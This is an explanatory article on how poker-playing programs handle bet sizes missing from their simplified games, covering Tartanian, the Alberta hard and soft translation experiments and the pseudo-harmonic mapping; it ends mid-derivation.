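# Off-tree bet sizes and action translation in poker AI

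## No-limit hold'em, the simplified game and bets outside it

Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em was for years the main benchmark for programs that play games with hidden information. Players may bet almost any amount, which makes the game far too large to solve. Researchers therefore had their programs solve a smaller version with only a handful of bet sizes, then use the resulting strategy in the real game. An off-tree bet is one whose size the smaller version leaves out, so the program has no strategy for it. For about a decade the standard remedy was action translation, which treats such a bet as one of the sizes in the smaller version. Since 2017 the strongest programs have instead computed a new response during play.

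### The rules and the size of the game

A hand begins with two forced bets, the small blind from one player and the big blind, which is twice as large, from the other. Each player receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds follows. Three shared cards are then dealt face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a betting round after each stage. On their turn, a player may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet (or check if there is nothing to match), or raise by putting in more than the opponent has put in. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

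Limit poker fixes the size of every bet. In no-limit poker, the first bet of a round must be at least one big blind, and each raise must be at least as large as the previous bet or raise, but players can bet up to their whole stack, meaning all the money they have left. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe the version that most research programs have played, with blinds of $50 and $100 and a stack of $20,000, or 200 big blinds, for each player at the start of every hand.

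*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the decision points in this version exactly. A decision point is everything a player can see on their turn: their own cards, the shared cards and the full sequence of bets. The game has about 6.4 × 10^161 of them, compared with 3.2 × 10^14 in the limit game. Nearly all of the difference comes from the betting, as a rule change at the Annual Computer Poker Competition shows. In 2009 the competition used blinds of $1 and $2 with $400 stacks, also 200 big blinds, which gave about 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. The 2010 rules multiplied every amount by fifty. The cards and the proportions stayed the same, but a player could now choose among up to 20,000 whole-dollar amounts instead of a few hundred, and the count rose by more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

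### Equilibrium, exploitability and the unit of measure

Programs for this game aim at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy assigns a probability to each action at each decision point. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts two points instead of one. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every choice earns zero on average against a player who does this.

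Suppose a player instead picks each option a third of the time. An opponent who always plays rock then ties a third of the rounds, loses one point in a third and wins two points in a third, for an average profit of a third of a point. No strategy wins more against the uniform strategy, so always playing rock is the best response to it. The uniform strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy would, which here is a third of a point.

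In poker one seat is worth more than the other, so even perfect play may lose a little from the worse seat. Over both seats the advantage cancels. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the appeal of equilibrium this way: a player who follows one and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to anybody. (It does not follow that they win as much as possible from a weak opponent.)

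Winnings and exploitability are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). With a $100 big blind, 1 mbb is ten cents. A player who always folds immediately loses 500 mbb with the small blind and 1,000 mbb with the big blind, or 750 mbb/h on average. By comparison, Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that no match among the three best programs of the 2016 competition was won by more than 24 mbb/h.

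Margins between programs are a poor guide to exploitability, since two programs may share a weakness that neither exploits. Nobody can compute an exact best response in the full game, but it is possible in a smaller one. Brown and Sandholm used a game with only two betting rounds, where perfect play from the worse seat loses about 37 mbb/h. They then solved a simplified version 0.02% as large. The resulting strategy for the worse seat loses 112 mbb/h to a best response, so its exploitability is 75 mbb/h. Yet the simplified solution estimated the seat's loss at 35 mbb/h, close to the true value. An accurate estimate of the game's value therefore doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit.

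### Solving a smaller game and looking up the answer

The standard method for approximating an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against itself over many iterations. At each decision point it keeps two numbers for every legal action. The first is accumulated regret, or how much more the player would have won so far by always choosing that action there. This regret is called counterfactual because the program weights it as though the player had deliberately steered towards that point. On the next iteration, the program gives each action with positive regret a probability in proportion to its regret. The second number records the average of the strategies played so far, which approaches an equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

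Johanson calculated that storing two numbers per action for the full no-limit game would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is 10^24 bytes). Some simplification is therefore unavoidable. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes three stages: build a smaller game that resembles the original, find an approximate equilibrium for it, and map that strategy back to the original.

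Researchers shrink the game in two ways. Card abstraction groups similar hands and plays every hand in a group the same way. On the flop, a player can face 1,286,792 combinations of private and shared cards, even after merging those that differ only in how the suits are labeled; Brown and Sandholm sorted these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups in their experiments. Action abstraction allows each player only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. A common, very sparse menu is fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in (a bet of the whole stack), and *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) still used it to train an agent. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the two kinds of abstraction together reduce about 10^160 situations to about 10^14.

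The solution of the simplified game, called the blueprint, is in effect a very large table. During play, the program looks up the group its hand belongs to and the sequence of bets so far, then picks an action at random according to the probabilities stored there.

Johanson remarks that an agent with a $20,000 stack probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet, so it can make sense to treat nearby bets alike. However, programs could handle only much coarser sets of bet sizes than that, and adding sizes does not always help. Sandholm cites cases in which a finer abstraction produced a worse strategy for the original game than a coarser one. He explains that the strategy is computed against an opponent who uses only the bet sizes in the abstraction, while a real opponent may use others. Still, in large games such as hold'em, finer abstractions have tended to produce stronger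 programs.

### A bet with no entry

Suppose the pot is $1,000 at the start of the flop and each player has $19,500 left. The first player may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $19,500, which makes 19,401 possible bets. The simplified game contains only three of them: half the pot, the pot, and all-in. The opponent bets $750, which is not one of the three.

The blueprint contains a complete plan for the rest of the hand after a bet of $500 or $1,000, but none after a bet of $750. Researchers represent the possible sequences of play as a tree that branches at every action, so they call a bet without a branch in the simplified game "off-tree". Brown and colleagues describe the optimal response to such an action as "undefined", which is accurate because the solver never computed a strategy for that position. If the program calls, the mismatch continues, since the real pot grows to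 $2,500 while the positions stored in the blueprint have pots of $2,000 or $3,000. To measure the effect of a missing bet size, Brown and Sandholm took a small game with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot and gave one player a strategy from a version without the 0.75 bet.

### Why the size of a bet matters

Responding to a $750 bet as if it were $500 or $1,000 can be a mistake, because the right response depends on the size of the bet in two ways, both of which follow from simple arithmetic.

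Let the pot be *P* and the bet *b* pots, so that the bet is *bP*. A player who calls and wins gains the pot and the bet, *P* + *bP*; a player who calls and loses is out *bP*; folding from here on costs nothing. If the caller wins with probability *p* and there is no more betting, calling breaks even when

*p*(*P* + *bP*) = (1 − *p*)*bP*, which gives *p* = *b*/(1 + 2*b*).

*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) gives the example of a $10 bet into a $30 pot. The caller risks $10 to win $40, so they need to win 20% of the time to break even.

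The other calculation takes the bettor's side. Suppose the bettor holds a worthless hand and bets as a bluff. If the opponent continues with a share *a* of their hands and folds the rest, the bluff gains *P* with probability 1 − *a* and loses *bP* with probability *a*. The two balance when

(1 − *a*)*P* = *a* · *bP*, which gives *a* = 1/(1 + *b*).

Poker players call this share the minimum defense frequency. If an opponent continues with a smaller share of hands, the bettor profits by betting any two cards.

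| Bet, in pots | Bet into a $1,000 pot | Winning chance needed to call, *b*/(1 + 2*b*) | Share of hands to continue with, 1/(1 + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | 25% | 2/3 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 33.3% | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | $1,500 | 37.5% | 2/5 |

In one of Ganzfried and Chiswick's small games, the bettor is equally likely to hold the best card or the worst, and the caller always holds one in between. With pot-sized bets, the equilibrium bettor bets every good card and half of the bad ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so a call wins one time in three, which is exactly how often it must win to break even.

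For the $750 bet, the formulas give a required winning chance of 30% and a continuing frequency of 4/7. Suppose the bet comes on the river, where no further betting can follow a call, and the program reads it as a pot-sized bet and continues with half its hands. Each worthless bluff then wins $1,000 half the time and loses $750 half the time, for an average profit of $125, or 1,250 mbb. If the program instead reads the bet as half the pot, it continues with two thirds of its hands. Bluffs then lose money, but the opponent's unbeatable hands win about $71 (710 mbb) more per bet than they would against correct play. Misreading the size also leads to bad individual calls. If the program treats a $1,500 bet as $1,000, it would wrongly call with a hand that has a 35% chance of winning, losing $100 on average.

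The minimum defense frequency is only a first approximation to equilibrium play. If the bettor always holds the best hand, for example, the caller should fold. Ganzfried and Chiswick define the bettor's range advantage as the probability that the bettor has the better hand, counting ties as half, given each player's range (the probability of each hand that player could hold). They solved 100,000 random versions of a ten-card game for each of three bet sizes and found that the caller continues with a smaller share of hands as the range advantage grows. Their rule of thumb subtracts half the range advantage from the minimum defense frequency and adds 0.25, with the result capped at the original frequency. With a range advantage of 0.7 and a pot-sized bet, the caller continues with 40% of hands instead of 50%. The result still depends on the bet size, so a program that misreads the size still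 starts from the wrong figure.

### Limiting one's own bets and misreading the opponent's

Action abstraction restricts both players, and the two restrictions are easy to confuse. A program that bets only the pot or all-in still plays legal poker, from positions it can represent exactly. If it also responds correctly to every opposing bet, it loses at most what the missing sizes would have earned it. That may be a real loss, but an opponent cannot increase it by betting unusual amounts.

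Misreading the opponent's bets is a separate problem, because the program then reasons about the wrong pot size. Schmid gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest modelled positions have 10,000 and 15,000. An agent that must use one of those positions cannot properly work out its pot odds, the amount it must call relative to what it can win. A program can limit the bet sizes it considers without misreading the opponent's bets. DeepStack, built by Moravčík and colleagues, considers only two or three bet sizes besides all-in when it plans ahead, but it starts each calculation from the real pot and never translates an opponent's bet. Programs that relied on a blueprint alone had both restrictions, and the opponent decided how far each bet would fall from the nearest modelled size.

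## Rounding bets to the nearest size: Tartanian and the Alberta experiments, 2007 to 2009

In 2007 the annual computer poker competition held a no-limit event with ten entries. Tartanian finished second but lost heavily to PokeMinn, which placed near the bottom. In *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold’em poker player*, Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008) explain how they built Tartanian and attribute the loss to its rule for off-tree bets.

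### Tartanian's bet sizes and its rule

Every hand in that event began with 1,000 chips per player and blinds of one and two chips. Stacks were therefore 500 big blinds deep, two and a half times as deep as in the later standard version, which left a wide gap between an ordinary bet and an all-in bet.

Gilpin and colleagues picked the bets they thought human players made most often, which were half the pot, the pot and all-in. They left out small bets because an opponent can call them with almost any hand. They also removed any bet that would commit more than half of a player's stack, since a player who has put in that much will nearly always call with the rest. They capped each betting round at three bets. Less than a week before the competition, they found a bug that forced them to drop the half-pot bet, so the version that played could only fold, check or call, bet the pot, or go all-in.

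When an opponent bet an amount that was not in its simplified game, Tartanian treated it as the closest amount that was, measured by the number of chips the opponent had put in. This works acceptably when the sizes in the simplified game are close together. For instance, if they include half-pot and pot-sized bets, the rule treats a bet of four-fifths of the pot as a pot-sized bet.

At the start of a hand, the known sizes are far apart. The small blind can put in one chip to call, five chips for a pot-sized raise, or 999 chips to go all-in. The midpoint between 5 and 999 is 502, so the rule treats a 500-chip raise as a five-chip raise. Gilpin and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows this can make the 500-chip raise with good hands and get calls from hands that are far too weak.

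### PokeMinn's 144-chip bets

PokeMinn finished ninth and lost to seven of its nine opponents. Against Tartanian it won 42.055 per hand over 20 matches of 1,000 hands, each played twice with the same cards and the seats swapped to reduce luck. The unit is uncertain. Gilpin and colleagues label it chips, which would make Tartanian's loss about 21,000 mbb/h. Schnizlein (2009), in *State Translation in No-Limit Poker*, gives the same figures in small bets, which equal big blinds in this game, so the loss would be about 42,000 mbb/h. Even the lower figure is 28 times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand.

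The loss lowered Tartanian's average over all nine opponents to about −3, the third worst in the field. Tartanian still came second because the competition repeatedly removed the biggest loser and recalculated the averages. PokeMinn was eliminated early, so Tartanian's loss to it no longer counted. Tartanian won about 1.8 per hand against the other eight opponents.

Schnizlein, who had helped write PokeMinn, hints that its no-limit version was written the night before the deadline. The program estimated the expected value of its actions in a model of the game and was not designed to attack Tartanian. But it happened to use bet sizes that were missing from Tartanian's menu, regularly putting in more than 100 chips before the flop, often 144, and then going all-in.

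Suppose PokeMinn opens from the small blind by putting in 144 chips and Tartanian calls. Each player now has 145 chips in the pot, for a total of 290. Tartanian treated the raise as 5 chips, because 144 is closer to 5 (a distance of 139) than to 999 (a distance of 855). It therefore follows its blueprint for a pot of 12. This difference between the real pot and the pot in the blueprint is called pot misperception, and here the real pot is about 24 times as large.

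PokeMinn now bets its remaining 855 chips. By the minimum defense frequency, 1/(1 + *b*), a player facing 855 chips into a pot of 290 should continue with about 25% of hands. In the blueprint's position, the same bet is 994 chips into a pot of 12, and the formula gives about 1%. A program that plays as if it were in that position folds almost everything, and each fold costs 145 chips, or 72.5 big blinds. The formula ignores the cards still to come, but Schnizlein learned from other competitors that Tartanian did repeatedly call the large first bet and then fold to the all-in bet.

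### From distances to ratios

Gilpin and colleagues addressed this by comparing ratios. If an opponent puts in *c* chips and the neighbouring sizes are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the program compares *c*/*d*₁ with *d*₂/*c* and chooses the size with the smaller ratio. For the 144-chip bet, 144/5 is 28.8 and 999/144 is about 6.9, so the program treats it as all-in. For the 500-chip raise, the ratios are 100 and about 2, so the program treats it as all-in too.

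Ratios suit the problem because increasing a bet from 5 chips to 10 changes the caller's odds a great deal, while increasing it from 500 to 505 hardly changes them. A program that misreads a 144-chip raise as all-in will still fold too often, but that mistake is much cheaper. Folding the big blind costs two chips, while calling the raise and folding later costs 145.

They also considered choosing between the two neighbouring sizes at random, with probabilities based on distance. The lower size would get probability 1 − (*c* − *d*₁)/(*d*₂ − *d*₁). They rejected this because the program would still read a 500-chip raise as five chips about half the time. It would misread PokeMinn's usual bet even more often, treating it as five chips 86% of the time. They expected the ratio rule to handle PokeMinn, but they did not replay the match to check.

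### Hard translation and its boundaries

Schnizlein went on to study the problem at the University of Alberta. In 2009 Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, gave the ratio rule a formal definition and tested what an opponent could do with it. They call any rule that maps each real sequence of play to exactly one sequence in the simplified game hard translation. The program goes through the bets in order and replaces each one with the most similar size it knows. Similarity here is geometric. For a real bet *b* and a known bet *b*′,

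*S*(*b*, *b*′) = *b*/*b*′ if *b* < *b*′, and *b*′/*b* otherwise.

The similarity is 1 when the two bets are equal and falls towards 0 as one becomes many times larger than the other.

The boundary between two known sizes is where a bet is equally similar to both. If a pot-sized bet is *p* chips and an all-in bet is *a* chips, a bet of *b* chips is on the boundary when *p*/*b* = *b*/*a*, or *b* = √(*pa*). The program treats anything above √(*pa*) as all-in and anything just below it as a pot-sized bet. The Alberta program could also treat a very small bet as a check. It counted a check as a bet of one chip, which puts the boundary between a check and a pot-sized bet at √*p*.

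With a pot of 100 chips and 950 left in each stack, the boundaries are √100 = 10 and √(100 × 950) ≈ 308, so the program treats every bet from 11 to 308 chips as a bet of 100. On the river, the last betting round, it continues with about half its hands against any of them. An opponent with a worthless hand can bet 11 chips, winning 100 half the time and losing 11 the other half, for an average profit of 44.5 chips. An opponent with an unbeatable hand can bet 308. The program calls this as often as it would call 100, so the bet earns 104 more chips on average than a pot-sized bet.

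An opponent can exploit this rounding knowing only that the program treats two bet sizes the same, because they can choose whichever size suits their hand. Schnizlein and colleagues contrast this with card abstraction. Players can't choose their cards, so an opponent who wants to profit from a card grouping must also know how the program plays that group.

The distortion also grows from one round to the next. Schnizlein works through the start of a hand with 500-big-blind stacks and a pot of four chips. The largest bet that the program treats as pot-sized is √(4 × 998), or 63 chips, and a call makes the real pot 130. If the opponent then makes the largest bet that still counts as pot-sized, √(130 × 935) or 348 chips, a call brings the real pot to 826. The program has recorded two pot-sized bets, so it calculates the pot as 36 chips.

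### Finding a boundary by betting

Someone who doesn't know a program's rule can work it out from its responses. Schnizlein describes an algorithm that tries 20 bet sizes spread evenly between the pot and all-in and counts how often the program folds, calls and raises against each. It assumes one set of frequencies below the boundary and another above it. It then calculates which boundary makes the observed responses most probable, and next tries the bet that should raise its confidence the most. It stops when one boundary has a probability of at least 99%.

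He ran it 100 times against each of five boundaries. On average it needed between 67 and 115 hands, and fewer than 100 for four of the five. It gave a wrong answer or ran out of time in at most 4% of the trials. Matches in the competitions of the time lasted thousands of hands, so an opponent could find the boundary early and profit from it for the rest of the match.

### Two opponents built on the boundaries

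The Alberta researchers wrote a simple attacker called naïvePA, which ignores its cards. It checks or calls until the flop, and after that it folds to any bet. If its opponent doesn't bet, naïvePA makes the largest bet that the opponent will round to pot-sized. On the turn it makes the smallest bet that the opponent will round to all-in.

In Schnizlein's example this means a bet of 63 chips on the flop and 349 on the turn. The turn bet risks 349 chips to win 130, so a pure bluff has to work about 73% of the time to break even. But the program is at a point in its blueprint where an opponent has bet 994 chips into a pot of 12, and it folds nearly every hand. If the program does call, naïvePA has risked 414 chips over the whole hand instead of its full stack of 1,000.

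Their other main attacker, written "+-", plays much more conventionally. It uses the same blueprint as its opponent and changes only the size of its bets. With a hand in the top quarter, it makes the largest bet that its opponent will still round to the intended size, and with any other hand it makes the smallest. The pots it wins are therefore larger than its opponent calculates, and the pots it loses are smaller.

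Five other opponents served as comparisons. One, "-+", reverses the rule and bets large with its weaker hands. Two more change each bet by one chip, one adding a chip with strong hands and subtracting one with weak hands, and the other doing the opposite. The last two play equilibrium strategies from simplified games in which the ordinary bet is 0.75 or 1.25 times the pot. They don't try to exploit translation, and their bets are off-tree only because those games use different bet sizes.

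### Soft translation

The team's remedy was soft translation, which picks between the two nearest known sizes at random. For a real bet *b* between known bets *b*₁ and *b*₂, the two weights are

*S*(*b*₁) = (*b*₁/*b* − *b*₁/*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁/*b*₂)

*S*(*b*₂) = (*b*/*b*₂ − *b*₁/*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁/*b*₂)

Both weights start from the ratios that hard translation uses. The program subtracts *b*₁/*b*₂ from each ratio and divides the result by 1 − *b*₁/*b*₂, so a bet exactly equal to a known size gives that size a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. It then divides each weight by their sum to get probabilities.

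For a bet of 0.75 times the pot and known sizes of 0.5 and 1, the ratio *b*₁/*b* is 2/3, *b*/*b*₂ is 3/4 and *b*₁/*b*₂ is 1/2. The weights are (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3 for the half-pot bet and (3/4 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2 for the pot-sized bet. Their sum is 5/6, so the program treats the bet as half the pot with probability 0.4 and as the full pot with probability 0.6. Hard translation would always treat it as the full pot, because 0.75 is above the boundary between the two sizes, √0.5, or about 0.71.

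The probabilities are equal at the old boundary and change gradually on either side of it. An opponent can no longer bet three times the pot and get the response to a pot-sized bet every time. For PokeMinn's 144 chips, the formula gives the five-chip reading a probability of about 18%.

The Alberta program samples one reading of each bet, because tracking both would multiply the number of combinations with each action. It seeds its random number generator with the hand number so that it reads the same bet the same way for the rest of the hand. Otherwise it could move to a part of the blueprint that its own earlier play should never have reached.

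Schnizlein and colleagues compare the idea to describing a motorcycle as a mixture of a bicycle and a car. They also acknowledge that equilibrium strategies mix their actions in precise proportions, and that a random choice between the right responses to a half-pot bet and a pot-sized bet may not be a good response to any bet in between.

### Results over ten million hands

They used the 500-big-blind game with blinds of $1 and $2, so one dollar a hand is 500 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand). The program could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. It played ten million hands against each opponent with each kind of translation, using the same blueprint throughout.

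| Opponent | Its winnings against hard translation | Its winnings against soft translation |
|---|---|---|
| naïvePA | $27.01 (13,505 mbb/h) | −$5.66 (−2,830 mbb/h) |
| "+-" | $5.42 (2,710 mbb/h) | $1.50 (750 mbb/h) |
| "-+" | −$5.16 (−2,580 mbb/h) | −$0.95 (−475 mbb/h) |
| One chip more with strong hands | $0.15 (75 mbb/h) | $0.11 (55 mbb/h) |
| One chip less with strong hands | −$0.14 (−70 mbb/h) | −$0.09 (−45 mbb/h) |
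| Bets 0.75 times the pot | $0.01 (5 mbb/h) | $0.07 (35 mbb/h) |
| Bets 1.25 times the pot | −$0.01 (−5 mbb/h) | −$0.02 (−10 mbb/h) |

According to the researchers, a strategy built on the same grouping of cards as the blueprint would have beaten every entry in the 2007 competition. But with hard translation, the blueprint lost 13,505 mbb/h to an opponent that ignored its own cards, 18 times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

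With soft translation, the program has about an even chance of reading each of naïvePA's two bets as pot-sized or all-in. According to Schnizlein, the attack works as intended a quarter of the time, when the program reads the first bet as pot-sized and the second as all-in. In half the hands the program reads the first bet as all-in, usually folds, and loses only the blinds. In the remaining quarter it reads both bets as pot-sized, and naïvePA has put over 400 chips into the pot with a random hand against an opponent willing to call.

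Against "+-" the program still lost 750 mbb/h, as much as if it had folded every hand. An opponent could still profit by varying its bet size with the strength of its hand, because the program sometimes treated a large bet as a smaller one.

Soft translation also won less from opponents who made mistakes. It won 475 mbb/h from "-+", compared with 2,580 for hard translation. Against the opponent that bet 0.75 times the pot, it lost 35 mbb/h, compared with 5 for hard translation. The standard deviations are 20 and 15 mbb/h, so the difference is small and uncertain, but soft translation showed no benefit there. When Schnizlein repeated the match with a slightly different method, soft translation again lost more, 30 mbb/h compared with 14.

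### Exact exploitability in Leduc hold'em

Testing against a list of hand-made opponents can't show how much a program would lose to the best possible one, so the researchers used Leduc hold'em, a research game small enough for a computer to calculate an exact best response. The deck has six cards in two suits and three ranks. Each player antes one chip, holds one private card and has 12 chips. There are two betting rounds, with one shared card dealt between them.

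They solved eight simplified versions, all of which allowed folding, calling and going all-in. The versions differed in whether they included bets of half the pot, the pot and twice the pot. None grouped cards together, so the exploitability comes entirely from the missing bet sizes and how the program handles them. The table gives a best response's winnings in antes per hand from each seat, and the averages cancel the advantage of the better seat. Leduc has no big blind, but Schnizlein treats one ante as its equivalent, so 1.24 antes corresponds to 1,240 mbb/h.

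| Bets besides all-in | Hard, seat 1 / seat 2 | Hard, average | Soft, seat 1 / seat 2 | Soft, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, pot, double | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Half, double | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Half, pot | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Half | 0.86 / 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.36 / 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Double | 0.84 / 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.51 / 1.13 | 0.82 |
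| Pot, double | 1.18 / 1.23 | 1.21 | 0.84 / 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Pot | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.24 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.93 |
| None | 1.19 / 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.74 |

Soft translation reduced exploitability in every row and from both seats, by between a fifth and a half on average. A Leduc player who always folds loses one ante per hand. Against a best response, four of the eight programs lost more than that with hard translation and none did with soft translation, although the one with pot-sized and double-pot bets lost only slightly less than one ante.

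The choice of bet sizes mattered as much as the translation rule. The four versions with a half-pot bet were the least exploitable under both rules. With soft translation, a program whose only bet size was all-in had an exploitability of 0.74, compared with 0.93 for one that also had the pot-sized bet. This is another case in which a more detailed simplification produced a worse strategy.

### The real pot or the pot in the blueprint

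After a misread bet, the real pot differs from the pot in the program's blueprint, and the program can measure the next bet against either one. The experiments above used the real pot. Schnizlein calls this real translation and compares it with abstract translation, which the Alberta programs normally used. This method measures each new bet against the blueprint's pot and corrects for the chips missing from that pot. If the real pot is 16, the blueprint's pot is 12 and the opponent bets 10, each player has put in two more chips than the blueprint records. The program therefore adds two to the bet and reads it as 12 into 12, a pot-sized bet. It also adjusts its own bets to bring the real pot back towards the blueprint's.

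This stops an opponent from inflating the pot twice. In the earlier example, where two oversized bets raised the real pot from 4 chips to 826, the correction limits the second bet to 50 chips and the pot to 230. With hard translation, "+-" won 2,711 mbb/h under real translation and 1,053 under abstract translation. Abstract translation was also less exploitable in almost every case in Leduc.

NaïvePA did better against abstract translation than against real translation. Once the program has corrected for the overlooked chips, a turn bet of about 51 chips counts as all-in, where real translation required 349. The bluff then risks only 51 chips to win 130. With abstract translation, naïvePA won 15,458 mbb/h against hard translation and still won 5,696 against soft translation. Soft translation's random choice between readings defeated naïvePA only when the second bet was large. Schnizlein found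 one Leduc result, also under abstract translation, in which soft translation was slightly worse than hard. With the double-pot menu, the figure for seat 2 rose from 0.61 to 0.63 antes.

Adjusting the program's own bets caused a separate problem. When the blueprint's action was a call but the real pot was too small, an early version made a small raise to correct the difference. Two copies of the program could keep raising each other until one folded or both were all-in. Having the program always call when the blueprint called cut the winnings of an attacker that always bet the smallest readable amount from 1,884 to 29 mbb/h. In Leduc, the same change cut a best response's winnings from 1.63 to 0.71 antes per hand.

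Schnizlein also tested a rule that removed every action that either of the two readings would never take. It turned naïvePA's profit of 5,696 mbb/h into a loss of 6,114 mbb/h and also beat "+-". Although the rule stopped both of these attackers, in Leduc it could make the program far easier to exploit. With the half-pot menu, the best response's winnings from seat 2 rose from 0.49 to 2.84 antes.

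### Extra sizes and the next competitions

A more direct defense is to add another known size in the gap. The Alberta team added a bet of ten times the pot, which made the simplified 500-big-blind game only 68% larger. Under hard translation, naïvePA's winnings fell from 12,252 to 451 mbb/h and those of "+-" from 1,623 to 324. In a pot of four chips, the largest bet that is translated to a pot-sized bet drops from 63 chips to about 12, so the opponent can distort the pot much less. Schnizlein calls the added bet a temporary measure and compares it to throwing a boulder into the Grand Canyon. Stack size has a similar effect. With 100-big-blind stacks and a set of allowed bets that included half-pot and ten-pot, naïvePA won 944 mbb/h against hard translation and lost 591 against soft.

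Hyperborean, Alberta's competition program, won the 2008 no-limit event with the ten-pot bet and hard translation. In 2009, when stacks were 200 big blinds, the team entered two versions. One used soft translation and more bet sizes. The other began each match by trying different raises and recording the opponent's responses. If a naïvePA or "+-" attack looked profitable against its model of the opponent, it used that attack. Otherwise it played an ordinary strategy.

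The exploiting version beat that year's two Tartanian entries by 2,120 and 3,530 mbb/h. Two years after PokeMinn exploited the same weakness by accident, a program designed to exploit it could still win several times what a player loses by folding every hand. The version with soft translation beat the two entries by about 470 and 460 mbb/h, and it beat the exploiting version by 60 mbb/h.

Off-tree bets were still winning chips in 2012, when Alberta entered a program that could choose a different bet size at each decision point. According to Gibson (2012), in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, it won many chips from the group's earlier no-limit programs by making bets outside their betting trees. In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* criticized the existing translation rules as heuristics without theoretical justification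 and proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping instead.

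## The pseudo-harmonic mapping, 2013

Soft translation made the Alberta program much harder to exploit, but there is no particular reason in poker theory to measure the similarity of bets by the ratio of their sizes. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that the existing rules were still highly exploitable and that most violated requirements any sensible rule should meet. They derived their replacement from a small poker game with an exact solution, by finding the interpretation of a bet that produces the correct response in that game.

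### What a translation rule should satisfy

Suppose an opponent bets *x* times the pot, and the nearest known sizes are *A* below and *B* above. A translation rule sets the probability *f*(*x*) that the program treats the bet as *A* rather than *B*. Under hard translation, *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1.

If the bet is exactly *A* or *B*, the program should use the response already computed for that size, so *f*(*A*) = 1 and *f*(*B*) = 0. If it sometimes treated a pot-sized bet as a half-pot bet, it would call too often, and opponents with unbeatable hands would win more from it. The probability should also fall as the bet grows from *A* to *B*. Otherwise a bet of 0.9 pots might get more calls than a bet of 0.6, and opponents with strong hands would have no reason to choose the smaller bet.

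The probability of mapping a bet to the smaller known size should also fall gradually as the bet grows. With known sizes of 1 and 20 pots, the hard geometric rule switches from the smaller to the larger at √20, or about 4.47 pots. On the last betting round, a program that follows this rule calls a bet of 4.47 pots half the time and a bet of 4.48 pots about 5% of the time. An opponent can exploit this by betting 4.47 pots with strong hands and 4.48 pots as a bluff.

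Changing the unit of money shouldn't change how a program interprets a bet either. In a pot of 100 chips, the Alberta program's boundary between a check and a pot-sized bet is 10, so it treats a bet of 5 as a check. If every amount is multiplied by fifty, as it was in the 2010 competition, the pot becomes 5,000 but the boundary rises only to about 71, so the program treats the equivalent bet of 250 as pot-sized.

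Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, adds a property that the best earlier rules lacked. The mapping should be Lipschitz continuous in *A* and *B*, meaning that a small change in a known size can cause only a proportionately small change in *f*. Alberta's soft rule lacks this property near a check. For example, a player may bet 5 chips into a pot of 500 when the known sizes are a check and a quarter of the pot. If the program counts a check as one chip, the soft rule reads the bet as a check 86% of the time. If it counts a check as zero chips, the rule never reads any bet as a check, however small. The pseudo-harmonic mapping reads the bet as a check 96% and 95% of the time in these two cases.

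### The clairvoyance game

The mapping comes from the no-limit clairvoyance game, which Ankenman and Chen solved. Ganzfried sets out its rules and solution in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022). As in Ganzfried and Chiswick's small game, the first player is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand and knows which it is, and the second player always holds a hand in between. The pot is 1, and each player has *n* left to bet. The first player checks or bets any amount *x* up to *n*, and the second can only call or fold.

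The second player calls with the minimum defense frequency, 1/(1 + *x*), so that the first player does equally well by bluffing or giving up. The first player makes *x*/(1 + *x*) bluffs for every bet with a winning hand, which leaves the second player indifferent between calling and folding.

With these frequencies, betting *x* earns the first player *x*/(2(1 + *x*)) pots more per hand than always checking, which is 0.25 pots for a pot-sized bet and 0.476 pots for a bet of twenty pots. Because this profit keeps rising with *x*, a perfect bettor always either bets everything or checks.

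### Deriving the formula

A program that knows only the sizes *A* and *B* calls them with probabilities 1/(1 + *A*) and 1/(1 + *B*). If it reads a bet of *x* as *A* with probability *f*, it calls that bet at an average rate between the two. Ganzfried and Sandholm's mapping sets this average equal to the correct rate:

*f*/(1 + *A*) + (1 − *f*)/(1 + *B*) = 1/(1 + *x*)

Solving for *f* gives

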